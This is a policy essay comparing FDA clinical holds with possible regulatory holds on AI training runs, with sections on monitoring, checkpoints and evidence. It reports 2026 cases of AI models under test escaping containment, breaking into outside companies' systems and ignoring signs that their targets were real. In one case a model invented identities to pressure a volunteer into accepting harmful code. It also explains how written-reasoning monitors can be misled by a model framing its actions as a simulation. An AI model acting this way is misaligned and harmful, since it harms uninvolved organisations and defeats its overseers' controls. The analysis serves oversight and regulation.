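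In some HIV studies, participants stop taking their medication so that researchers can see whether the virus returns. If it does, they can infect a sexual partner, and doctors have reported such cases. One proposal was to designate partners as study participants so that the research rules would cover them. *How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies* rejects that idea because nobody is studying the partners or collecting information on them, and it favours protecting them in other ways. Lawmakers could likewise protect the public from an AI training run without treating them as trial subjects.

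In a proposed trial of the Zika virus, an infected volunteer might have harmed someone else's pregnancy, because Zika can cause severe birth defects and pass between sexual partners. An independent panel concluded that such a trial could be ethical in principle if it adequately protected subjects and bystanders, but that it was not justified at the time. According to The Hastings Center, it wasn't clear that the trial would speed up a vaccine enough to justify the risk to either group.

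Members of that panel later argued in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018) that existing regulation and ethics oversight deal poorly with bystander risk. They proposed an extra layer of review for certain contentious trials. According to UW Newsroom's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*, a small group drawn from a national database of reviewers would judge a trial's merit and the precautions it needed, and publish its opinion.

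FDA considers one kind of risk to bystanders. Some gene therapies use a virus to carry genes into a patient's cells, and the patient may shed some of that virus in saliva, urine or faeces, which could expose family members and health workers. In its 2015 guidance on shedding, FDA asks sponsors to measure it, starting in Phase 1 if the virus can reproduce. FDA can therefore ask about people outside the trial, even though the risk ground for a clinical hold refers only to trial subjects.

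Since 1996, FDA's rules have also allowed some trials to enroll patients without their consent when a life-threatening emergency, such as cardiac arrest, leaves them unable to give it. Researchers must first consult representatives of the community where the trial will take place and tell the public about it, though the community cannot veto the trial. For a frontier model, the affected community could be the entire public, which a legislature normally represents.

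These cases weaken the contrast with AI. Still, the bystanders in most of them are close to a known participant, as a partner, relative, nurse or neighbour. Researchers can often warn them and trace an infection to its source. A model that reaches the internet can affect an organisation on another continent that has no connection with the developer.

### The rule on long-range effects

The ethics rules also exclude a large category of risk. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), an ethics board weighs the risks that may result from the research itself, but should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. This makes it harder for board members to block a sound study whose results might be used in ways they dislike.

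Much of the risk from AI arises after training. Someone might use a finished model to design a biological weapon, or a company might use it to build a more powerful successor that nobody can control. If an AI regulator followed the same rule, it would have to set aside most of these dangers and would lose much of the reason for stopping a training run.

The rule is easier to defend for drugs because FDA weighs the effects on future patients when it decides whether to approve a drug for sale. A training regulator would itself have to consider a model's later use, because no other US official would be sure to do so.

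It's also debatable whether a trained model counts as "knowledge gained". A drug trial produces data that needs much more work before it can affect the world, whereas a training run produces a working system that can write software the same day. A regulator could reasonably treat the model's own actions during training and testing as direct risks of the research, and what other people later do with the model as a long-range effect. Even under the narrow rule, the regulator could then act if a model in training broke into a stranger's computers.

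### The pauses on gain-of-function research

The US pauses on gain-of-function research are a closer precedent for protecting the general public. In this research, scientists give a virus or other microbe new abilities, sometimes making it more transmissible or more deadly, to learn how it might evolve. An accident could start an epidemic among people who had no part in the experiment.

In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route. It also asked researchers who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health initially halted 21 projects and later let 10 of them continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services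 adopted a process for reviewing such experiments before funding them. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a replacement policy.

In 2014 the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, although there were no enrolled subjects and no member of the public had been injured. It based the decision on accidents in other kinds of laboratory work and on a judgement about what this class of experiments might produce. A hold on AI training would often have to be justified in the same way.

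But the pauses were much blunter than a clinical hold. Officials stopped a whole category of work without finding fault with each project, and the first pause lasted more than three years. They also acted through funding, which did not restrict privately financed research. That method would have little effect on frontier AI, because companies pay for most of the training themselves.

Virologists could also tell roughly which experiments the 2014 pause covered, because it named three groups of viruses and two properties. AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it, so a rule covering any training run likely to produce dangerous hacking ability would leave much more room for dispute.

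### Models that entered other organisations' systems in 2026

Until 2026, the risk of a model harming outsiders before its release was largely theoretical. That year OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that during cybersecurity tests their models had entered the computer systems of other organisations, none of which had agreed to take part.

The most serious case began during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs in May and June for research models that the company did not plan to release. In many of these runs, OpenAI had not given the models internet access or a way to communicate, but they found ways to get online and communicate. An internal team saw signs of this in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how widely the models were communicating,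 and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests after some repairs.

Within days, models under test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring. On 16 July it reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and did not yet know which model was responsible.

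OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and its investigators connected the two events the next day. Hugging Face had stopped the activity before OpenAI made contact, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged. OpenAI later found that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. The search covered 141,006 test runs, and the incidents involved six of those runs and three outside organisations. The earliest dated from April.

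In the case that Anthropic considered most harmful, a model obtained credentials and accessed several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before publishing its report, and neither had noticed anything.

The first search also missed a January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it in August among additional test runs with internet access, which it found while preparing records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including some from reinforcement learning, and found nothing else as severe.

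Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had entered another company's systems (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta told Fortune that it was still investigating and would publish a full account (Osmonbekov, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, 2026).

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the model stopped once it identified the companies as real. According to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, it took no information from them. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google learned of the intrusions at the end of July but thought they did not require public disclosure. Google confirmed them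 on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator, had a similar problem during a cybersecurity test in which it had deliberately given models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, the model invented online identities to pressure a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of its security alert and found no resulting harm. However, it said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

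| Tester | Outsiders affected | Intrusion or first action | Discovery | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and accounts on four other services | About 11 July | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 19 July | Five days at most for Hugging Face, eight for OpenAI |
| Anthropic, first three cases | Three organisations | From April | 23–24 July, in a review of records | Up to three or four months |
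| Anthropic, fourth case | Outside systems | January | August, while preparing records for METR | Seven months |
| Google | Three companies | May | Late July, when the testing company told Google | Two to three months |
| AISI | A software project and people connected with it | 25 July | 28 July, by security alert | Three days |

Anthropic, Meta and Google were using tests from the same company, Irregular, which had left internet access open by mistake. Irregular told Sabin that the Google intrusions involved the same security issues as the incidents at other AI companies, so the three companies' disclosures may reflect one badly configured set of tests more than three separate failures. OpenAI's case is different because its models broke through controls meant to keep them off the internet.

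The models' behaviour contributed as well. Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (training a model to act as its developer intends). In September, it concluded that its models had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model recognised that its target was a real company and carried on, while another stopped when it realised this. But when researchers reran the second model from earlier points in the incident, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped only by luck.

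The known damage was modest, and nobody was physically hurt. All the confirmed intrusions happened in tests of hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards switched off so that evaluators could measure what the models could do. A regulator deciding on a training hold would want results from this kind of test. If it asked developers to run more of these tests, it would also have to make sure the tests were properly contained.

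### Consent and early warning

The FDA can stop a trial even when every subject has agreed to the risk. A government that protects consenting volunteers has at least as much reason to protect people who were never asked. Healthy volunteers in Phase 1 trials are also usually paid, while the companies whose systems the models entered gained nothing from the tests and had to repair those systems afterwards.

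The public's lack of consent doesn't by itself justify a power to stop training, because drivers and chemical plants also put strangers at risk without their permission. Governments mostly deal with those risks through safety standards and lawsuits, although aviation regulators can also ground an aircraft. Opponents of a training hold could add that the public benefits from AI. Relying on standards and lawsuits is reasonable for harms like those of 2026, since Hugging Face knows whose models broke in and can seek compensation. It would work poorly for a disaster that costs more than the developer could ever pay, or for harm that nobody can trace. The case for a public power to stop training depends mainly on those risks.

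The lack of an enrolled group also makes it harder to know when to use such a power. In a drug trial such as lorigerlimab's, doctors know which patients to watch. An AI regulator would have no list of exposed people to check and could not rely on victims to raise the alarm. Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days, but it is a technology company with its own AI-based monitoring, and the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing.

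A regulator could watch the model instead. Developers can record each command a model gives, and this record is in some ways fuller than a patient's medical chart. They can also count test runs when they cannot count the people at risk, as AISI did when it found problems in 10 of 122 runs. But Anthropic had the evidence in its own files for months before anyone looked. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was taken aback by how long developers took to detect the behaviour and by the lack of real-time monitoring.

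Better monitoring would help, but it has weaknesses. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on records of the incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the harmful software case, because the reasoning described the situation as a simulation and the monitor's assessment relied on that description. Doctors at Northwick Park, by contrast, could measure a volunteer's blood pressure without relying on his account of it.

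An AI law would need to require monitoring as well as incident reporting, because a developer can't report what it has not noticed. Drug sponsors must do both in their trials. In an August letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for tests of frontier models. If the testing standards included live monitoring by someone outside the team running the test, a regulator could learn of an intrusion in time to stop it.

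## What a stop leaves in existence

A drug can only harm people who take it, so a hold removes most of the danger as soon as dosing stops. The remaining supply sits unused in a pharmacy or warehouse. After a training run stops, the developer still has a model that it can use, change or copy, and that someone else might steal.

Drug holds do leave some danger behind. Some drugs stay in the body for weeks, and side effects can appear long after the last dose. Gene therapies are the extreme case because one infusion may permanently alter a patient's cells. The FDA recommends that sponsors follow some of these patients for up to 15 years.

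A company would also find it hard to keep using a drug on clinical hold in secret. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the insurance market acts as an unofficial check on unapproved medicine, because insurers want a recognised provider and a listed product before they pay. No such check applies to a developer that uses a held model internally.

### What a developer can do with a checkpoint

How much a stopped run leaves behind depends on when it stops. A checkpoint from the first minutes of pretraining produces garbled text, but one from a few days later can write fluently. A checkpoint from the last weeks has most of the abilities of the finished pretrained model, and one from the reinforcement learning stage may already be able to write software and use tools on its own.

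Suppose a developer is training a model with 1 trillion weights (N) on 20 trillion tokens (D) in a 100-day run. By the 6ND rule, the run takes 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ a day. Each day uses about four times as much computation as GPT-3's entire training.

Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, because training also requires calculating how to adjust the weights. To generate a token, the computer passes the text through the model once, with about one multiplication and one addition for each weight. For a model with a trillion weights, that is about 2 × 10¹² operations.

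If a regulator stops the run and the developer uses the idle chips to run the latest checkpoint, the cluster can generate

(1.2 × 10²⁴) ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10¹¹ tokens a day,

or 600 billion. The size of the model cancels out of the calculation. For a run of T days, the answer is (6ND ÷ T) ÷ 2N, which simplifies to 3D ÷ T.

One copy of a model running continuously at 50 tokens a second produces about 4.3 million tokens a day. The idle cluster could therefore run roughly 140,000 copies at once. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the chips do as much useful arithmetic when they generate text as when they train. In practice, chips generating text spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, and long documents add operations that the 2N rule leaves out. At a tenth of the assumed efficiency, the cluster could still run about 14,000 copies.

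The developer could also change the held model. Fine-tuning it on another billion tokens would take 6 × 10²¹ operations, which the cluster could finish in about seven minutes. A billion tokens is enough text to teach a model a good deal about a narrow subject, including a dangerous one.

A developer could also get around an order that stops only the run by using distillation, which means training a second model to imitate the output of the first. The held model could generate 1 trillion tokens in less than two days, and the developer could use them to train a new model with 100 billion weights in another half a day. The new model would probably be weaker than the original. But its own training would take only 6 × 10²³ operations, far below the thresholds in the EU and California laws, so a regulator that looked only at the size of runs would miss it.

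### Theft and deletion

Someone who steals a batch of an experimental drug gets a limited number of doses. Making more requires a laboratory and some skill, even for a thief who knows the chemical structure. A thief can copy stolen model weights without limit, and the developer cannot recall them.

At two bytes per weight, the model in the example takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. An intruder with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about four and a half hours. A few dozen high-end chips would be enough to run it, compared with the tens of thousands used to train it.

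A hold doesn't reduce this risk by itself, because if the developer's security is poor, the checkpoint remains as exposed as it was before training stopped. OpenAI and Anthropic have both treated protecting weights as part of slowing down. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists stronger weight protection and encryption among the company's new controls. Anthropic gave weight security as one of its two main reasons for postponing its next large run.

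A regulator could go further and order the developer to delete the checkpoint. This would resemble the termination of an IND, after which the sponsor must recall or dispose of unused drug. Deletion would destroy work that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, as well as the evidence investigators need to find out what went wrong. The regulator also couldn't be certain that no copy remained. Deletion makes sense as a last resort for a model that nobody expects to make safe, but a hold is supposed to be temporary.

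### Restarting after a stop

A training run survives an interruption much better than a clinical trial does. When a trial stops, patients miss doses and visits, and some leave for other treatments. Doctors and nurses at the trial sites move to other work. The patients who come back may differ from those who stay away, which would make the results harder to interpret.

Interrupting treatment can greatly reduce a trial's ability to detect a drug's effect. To keep the comparison fair, analysts usually count patients in the group to which the trial assigned them, even if they stopped taking the drug. The interruption therefore makes the drug look less effective than it is. The number of patients needed to detect an effect rises roughly with the inverse square of its size, so if the apparent effect shrinks by a fifth, a trial that needed 300 patients now needs about 300 ÷ 0.8², or 470.

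A developer can load a checkpoint, return to the same place in the training data and carry on. It loses only the work done since the last save, and the finished model should be about as good as it would have been without the interruption. Reinforcement learning is harder to resume exactly if the developer changed the tasks or rewards during the hold, although the regulator may have imposed the hold to bring about those changes.

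If each chip in the example does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster has about 35,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving them idle costs about $1.7 million a day. The developer can avoid most of this loss by using the chips to serve customers or do other research, but a drug sponsor can't reassign patients who are partway through treatment.

A training hold also leaves the public with the models it already has. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the delay did not affect the availability of Anthropic's current models. In a held trial, by contrast, patients may lose access to a drug that was helping them. A mistaken training hold would therefore do less lasting damage than a mistaken clinical hold, apart from any ground the developer lost to competitors. This is a good argument for letting a regulator impose short training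 holds, but because training is so easy to restart, a short hold may change very little.

### OpenAI's voluntary partial hold

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI imposed something like a partial hold on itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two triggers: the Hugging Face intrusion in July, and early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released and that had no part in the intrusion, might have "Critical" hacking ability. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

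The company stopped several activities at different times. Immediately after the intrusion, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It reviewed each affected job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, while engineers strengthened the research environments and attacked them to find weaknesses.

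On 7 August, after concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level, OpenAI paused all internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. The pause covered more than training but, like an FDA partial hold, let other work continue.

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. In the meantime, the company did smaller training runs and tests to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. Many other Astra jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. The order matters because a developer that stops everything also stops the research that might answer the concern.

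OpenAI expanded its monitoring with the restart. It had previously concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, and had not monitored every job in which a model used tools. Under the new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. If an alert concerns a serious breach and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

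OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running it, though the figure varies widely between jobs. On that estimate, a developer that uses 100,000 chip-hours to run a model would need another 20,000 to monitor it. A competitor not bound by a similar rule could avoid this substantial expense.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, after the company put its new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. OpenAI also published test results for Astra. In one test, based on the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face intrusion, models could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried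 to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused it permission to act.

These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence for restarting the run, because the tests covered the version of Astra that OpenAI already had and the held run was for future versions. More reinforcement learning could change how the model behaves. The new security requirements are more relevant to the decision, since they apply to the environment where the run takes place. However, OpenAI described them in general terms and decided for itself that it had met them. FDA has to agree before a held clinical trial restarts, but no outside body had to agree to this restart.

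OpenAI told the White House about its plan to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but did so voluntarily. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and extra safety checks had delayed the release by some weeks.

Despite the new safeguards, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on 24 October. The incident suggests that the first repairs were incomplete, and a regulator would have had good reason to ask for more before lifting a hold. It doesn't prove that the August restart was a mistake, since good monitoring should reveal faults that earlier went unnoticed.

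### Anthropic's two pauses

Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after two incidents it had reported in late July. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes changes much like OpenAI's. Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Since April, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

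Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan the pauses were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable across the leading companies, and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. The two companies chose what to pause, when to pause it and when to resume, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether either pause was long enough.

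Anthropic's second pause came before the training run had begun. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. More than 100 technical employees moved from work such as pretraining and reinforcement learning to safety projects, according to Rojas.

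Stopping before the training run starts avoids the checkpoint problem for the new model, because there are no weights yet to use or steal. It resembles a hold placed on a new IND before anyone has taken the drug. Anthropic can also improve its security before it has the more valuable model to protect, which is much better than doing so afterwards.

Still, outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on their later training anyway. Another replied that a public promise makes cheating riskier, since an employee could expose it. Both points are reasonable. An independent record of how Anthropic used its chips before and during the delay would largely settle the question.

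Voluntary commitments are also easy to withdraw. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control it, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026, as Axios noted.

### Stopping the run, the model's use or the research

A training hold could stop the training run, the use of the model inside the company, or the wider research that produces better models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, has estimated how much time each kind of stop would gain. Most of the estimates are from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), and the one for a limit on research is from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

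| What stops | Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run | Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| Use of new models in AI research | 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| Use of new models in AI research | 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
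| Use of new models in AI research | 60- to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Research | 15 percent cap on computing power for improving capabilities | Start of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The rows are not exactly comparable because the milestones differ. Lifland's figures are medians with wide ranges, and Larsen and Dean call theirs a rough estimate. The group also wants much stronger restrictions than Amodei does, and low estimates for Amodei's measures support its case. However, the rows differ enough that moderate errors would not change their order.

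Postponing a pretraining run gains so little time because everything else continues. Researchers keep testing new methods, with help from existing models, and can use what they learn when the run begins. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, but even several times that would be far less than six weeks. Existing models already help considerably. ABC News reports that METR, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed much of the increase to AI.

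A limit on pretraining has the same weakness even if it lasts much longer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token, so a model that always gave that token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Pachocki acknowledged that such a limit would miss advances outside pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but prefers other measures. It adds that a developer could evade the limit, for example by building a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear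 weaker than it was.

These estimates measure delay, but a hold can serve other purposes. The FDA does not impose holds to slow down medicine. If a developer uses a two-week stop to repair a faulty test environment, the stop has succeeded even if the next model arrives on schedule. The estimates matter more when the concern is the speed of progress, or when a safety problem might take years to solve, because a hold on one run would then help very little.

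### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict how a model is used, rather than its training. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

To get the two-month estimate, Lifland assumed that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, and called this assumption generous. A real law would probably exempt small improvements, so a developer might be able to introduce a large gain in several steps, each too small to trigger the wait.

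Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model of AI progress to estimate the delay to a later milestone, superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because slower research at one stage also delays the stages after it. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind. Both analyses rely on the same model of AI progress, so their agreement is little evidence that the model is right.

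*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a draft rule for a waiting period. The developer would calculate a hash of each checkpoint, a short code that identifies the exact weights, and send it to an auditor. For a fixed period, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. In an emergency, the auditor could allow earlier use of a named checkpoint, for example to fight a model that was already causing damage.

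The draft lets training continue during the wait. Its author feared that if training had to stop, developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing, and better methods would build up and produce a sudden jump in capability when training resumed. This is a serious objection to stopping only the training run. A regulator that halted training for six months but left research alone might see a larger jump at the end than if it had let the developer proceed in small, tested steps.

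Two writers propose tying companies' internal use of AI models to public release. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Brinton calculated from METR's data that Anthropic's internal models averaged about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that a model be in public use for at least 90 days before a company may use it to help build its successor.

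Releasing a model under a hold would be dangerous because the regulator has intervened over doubts about its safety, although public release would expose problems that a company's own testers might miss. If a model is too dangerous to release, the developer should also not be able to use thousands of copies of it to develop the next one.

### Limits on research

Larsen and Dean propose a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable. They count experiments on algorithms and data, the production of training data, training, and the internal use of models for any of these. In their example, a company devotes 64 percent of its computing power to such work and 19 percent to its customers. Most of the computing power freed by the cap would go to customers and safety work.

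The one-year estimate assumes a cap of 15 percent from January 2027. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting research's share of computing power from 64 percent to 15 percent reduces the amount available by a factor of about 4.3. If a company's total computing power triples every year, it would take about 1.3 years to make up the loss. The calculation leaves out the effect of AI on research, which could shorten or lengthen the delay, but it shows that a year is a plausible order of magnitude.

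*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures AI capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. In its theoretical model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of time horizon, unless AI starts to improve software rapidly without extra chips. The relationship between training computation and time horizon within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, was consistent with this. But many supporters of a cap worry about exactly that kind of rapid software improvement, so the result is less reassuring than it looks.

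Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define capabilities research precisely, because an experiment that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful. They would count work with both effects as capabilities research, which discourages cheating but also penalises some safety work. They also want companies to log every job on their chips, publish the totals and let an independent auditor verify them. A regulator would need similar records for almost any kind of training hold.

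In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo judge compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They think the best policy would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has a more lasting effect. They say they may well change their minds, and that if one measure turns out to be much more feasible, people should push for that one.

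### What an order would have to cover

A training hold should state what the developer may still do with the held model. A complete ban on use, though simple, would prevent the developer from testing the model to answer the regulator's concerns. Drug sponsors avoid this problem because a hold on human trials still allows animal studies, such as the dog studies FDA expected Vanda to do. An AI developer has to test the model by running it, which is how the intrusions of 2026 happened. The order could allow named safety tests in an isolated environment, with live monitoring and a limit on computing power. One percent of the cluster in the earlier example would still produce 6 billion tokens a day, enough for 6,000 tests of a million tokens each.

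The same restrictions would have to apply to anything the developer makes from the held model, including fine-tuned versions, smaller models distilled from it, and training data it has generated. Otherwise the developer could obey the order and still have a close substitute within days.

The order would also need to protect the weights. It could require the developer to encrypt every copy, keep a list of where each one is, and record who opens it. Hashes would help an auditor confirm that a stored file had not changed, but they would not help find altered copies, because changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. The auditor would therefore also need access to the developer's storage and job records.

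A stop also leaves the developer with idle chips. If the order named only one run, the developer could start another with a slightly different design and call it a new model. The order should therefore cover runs meant to produce a similar or more capable model. For a wider pause, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies could be required to spend all their computing power on running models instead of improving them. This would keep revenue coming in and would be easier to check than a list of forbidden experiments. The rule would have to specify that the work must be for customers, because otherwise the developer could legally use the whole cluster for its own research.

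The reason for the hold should determine whether the regulator also restricts the surrounding research. If a test environment is insecure, the regulator can stop the work that uses it and let the company's other work continue, much as OpenAI did. If the concern is that a model is speeding up the development of its successors, the order has to keep that model out of AI research and probably limit the computing power used for such research. Stopping only the training run would leave the developer with the model that caused the concern and a large cluster to run it on.

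## What evidence can start and end a hold

The FDA can often justify a hold by counting injuries. Before a drug trial begins, the sponsor writes down which injuries matter, how severe they must be, and often how many would stop the trial. The sponsor can later use the same kind of count to show that a lower dose or a new precaution has solved the problem. AI developers also test their models and count failures, but they can't count the disasters that most worry supporters of a training hold, because those disasters have never happened.

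### How drug trials turn harm into numbers

Cancer researchers grade side effects on a scale that the US National Cancer Institute maintains. Grade 1 is mild, grade 2 moderate, grade 3 severe, grade 4 life-threatening and grade 5 fatal. Many grades depend on measurements, so two hospitals with the same blood result will record the same grade. For example, if a patient had normal levels of the liver enzyme ALT before treatment, a rise to twice the upper limit of normal is grade 1, and a rise to six times the limit is grade 3.

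A safety endpoint is a defined, measurable harm that a trial counts. Protocols for early cancer trials usually class some of these harms as dose-limiting toxicities, typically any reaction of grade 3 or worse that the drug probably caused within the first three or four weeks of treatment.

The traditional way to choose a dose is the 3+3 design. Doctors give three patients the same dose, and if none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three get a higher one. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and doctors raise it only if none of those three has a dose-limiting toxicity. If two or more patients at the same dose have one, that dose is too high.

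Suppose each patient independently has a probability p of a dose-limiting toxicity. The chance that the first three all avoid it is (1 − p)³. The chance that exactly one of them has it is 3p(1 − p)², and the next three must then all avoid it, which multiplies this by another (1 − p)³. The total chance that the dose rises is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵.

| True risk of severe toxicity (p) | None of three | One of three, then none of three | Chance that the dose rises |
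|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 97.0% | 2.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 percent | 72.9% | 17.7% | 91% |
| 30 percent | 34.3% | 15.1% | 49% |
| 50 percent | 12.5% | 4.7% | 17% |

The design is crude, and statisticians have since developed better methods. If a dose severely harms 30 percent of patients, the design flags it only about half the time. But a drug has to pass at every dose, so one that severely harms 30 percent of patients at one dose and 50 percent at the next would pass both only about one time in twelve.

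Larger trials often have stopping rules. A protocol might require a pause if three of the first ten patients have a severe reaction. If the true rate is 10 percent, which the doctors might accept for a serious disease, the trial would pause by mistake about 7 percent of the time. At a true rate of 40 percent, it would pause 83 percent of the time. The sponsor can calculate these figures before anyone takes the drug and change the rule if it would pause too often at acceptable rates or too rarely at dangerous ones.

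When a trial records no cases of some harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how common the harm could be. If each patient's risk is p, the chance that n independent patients all escape the harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95 percent confidence, which is close to 3/n because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Zero cases in 300 patients are therefore compatible with a true risk of up to 1 percent, and zero in 3,000 with a risk of up to 0.1 percent. This is why doctors often discover a drug's rarest side effects only after it goes on sale.

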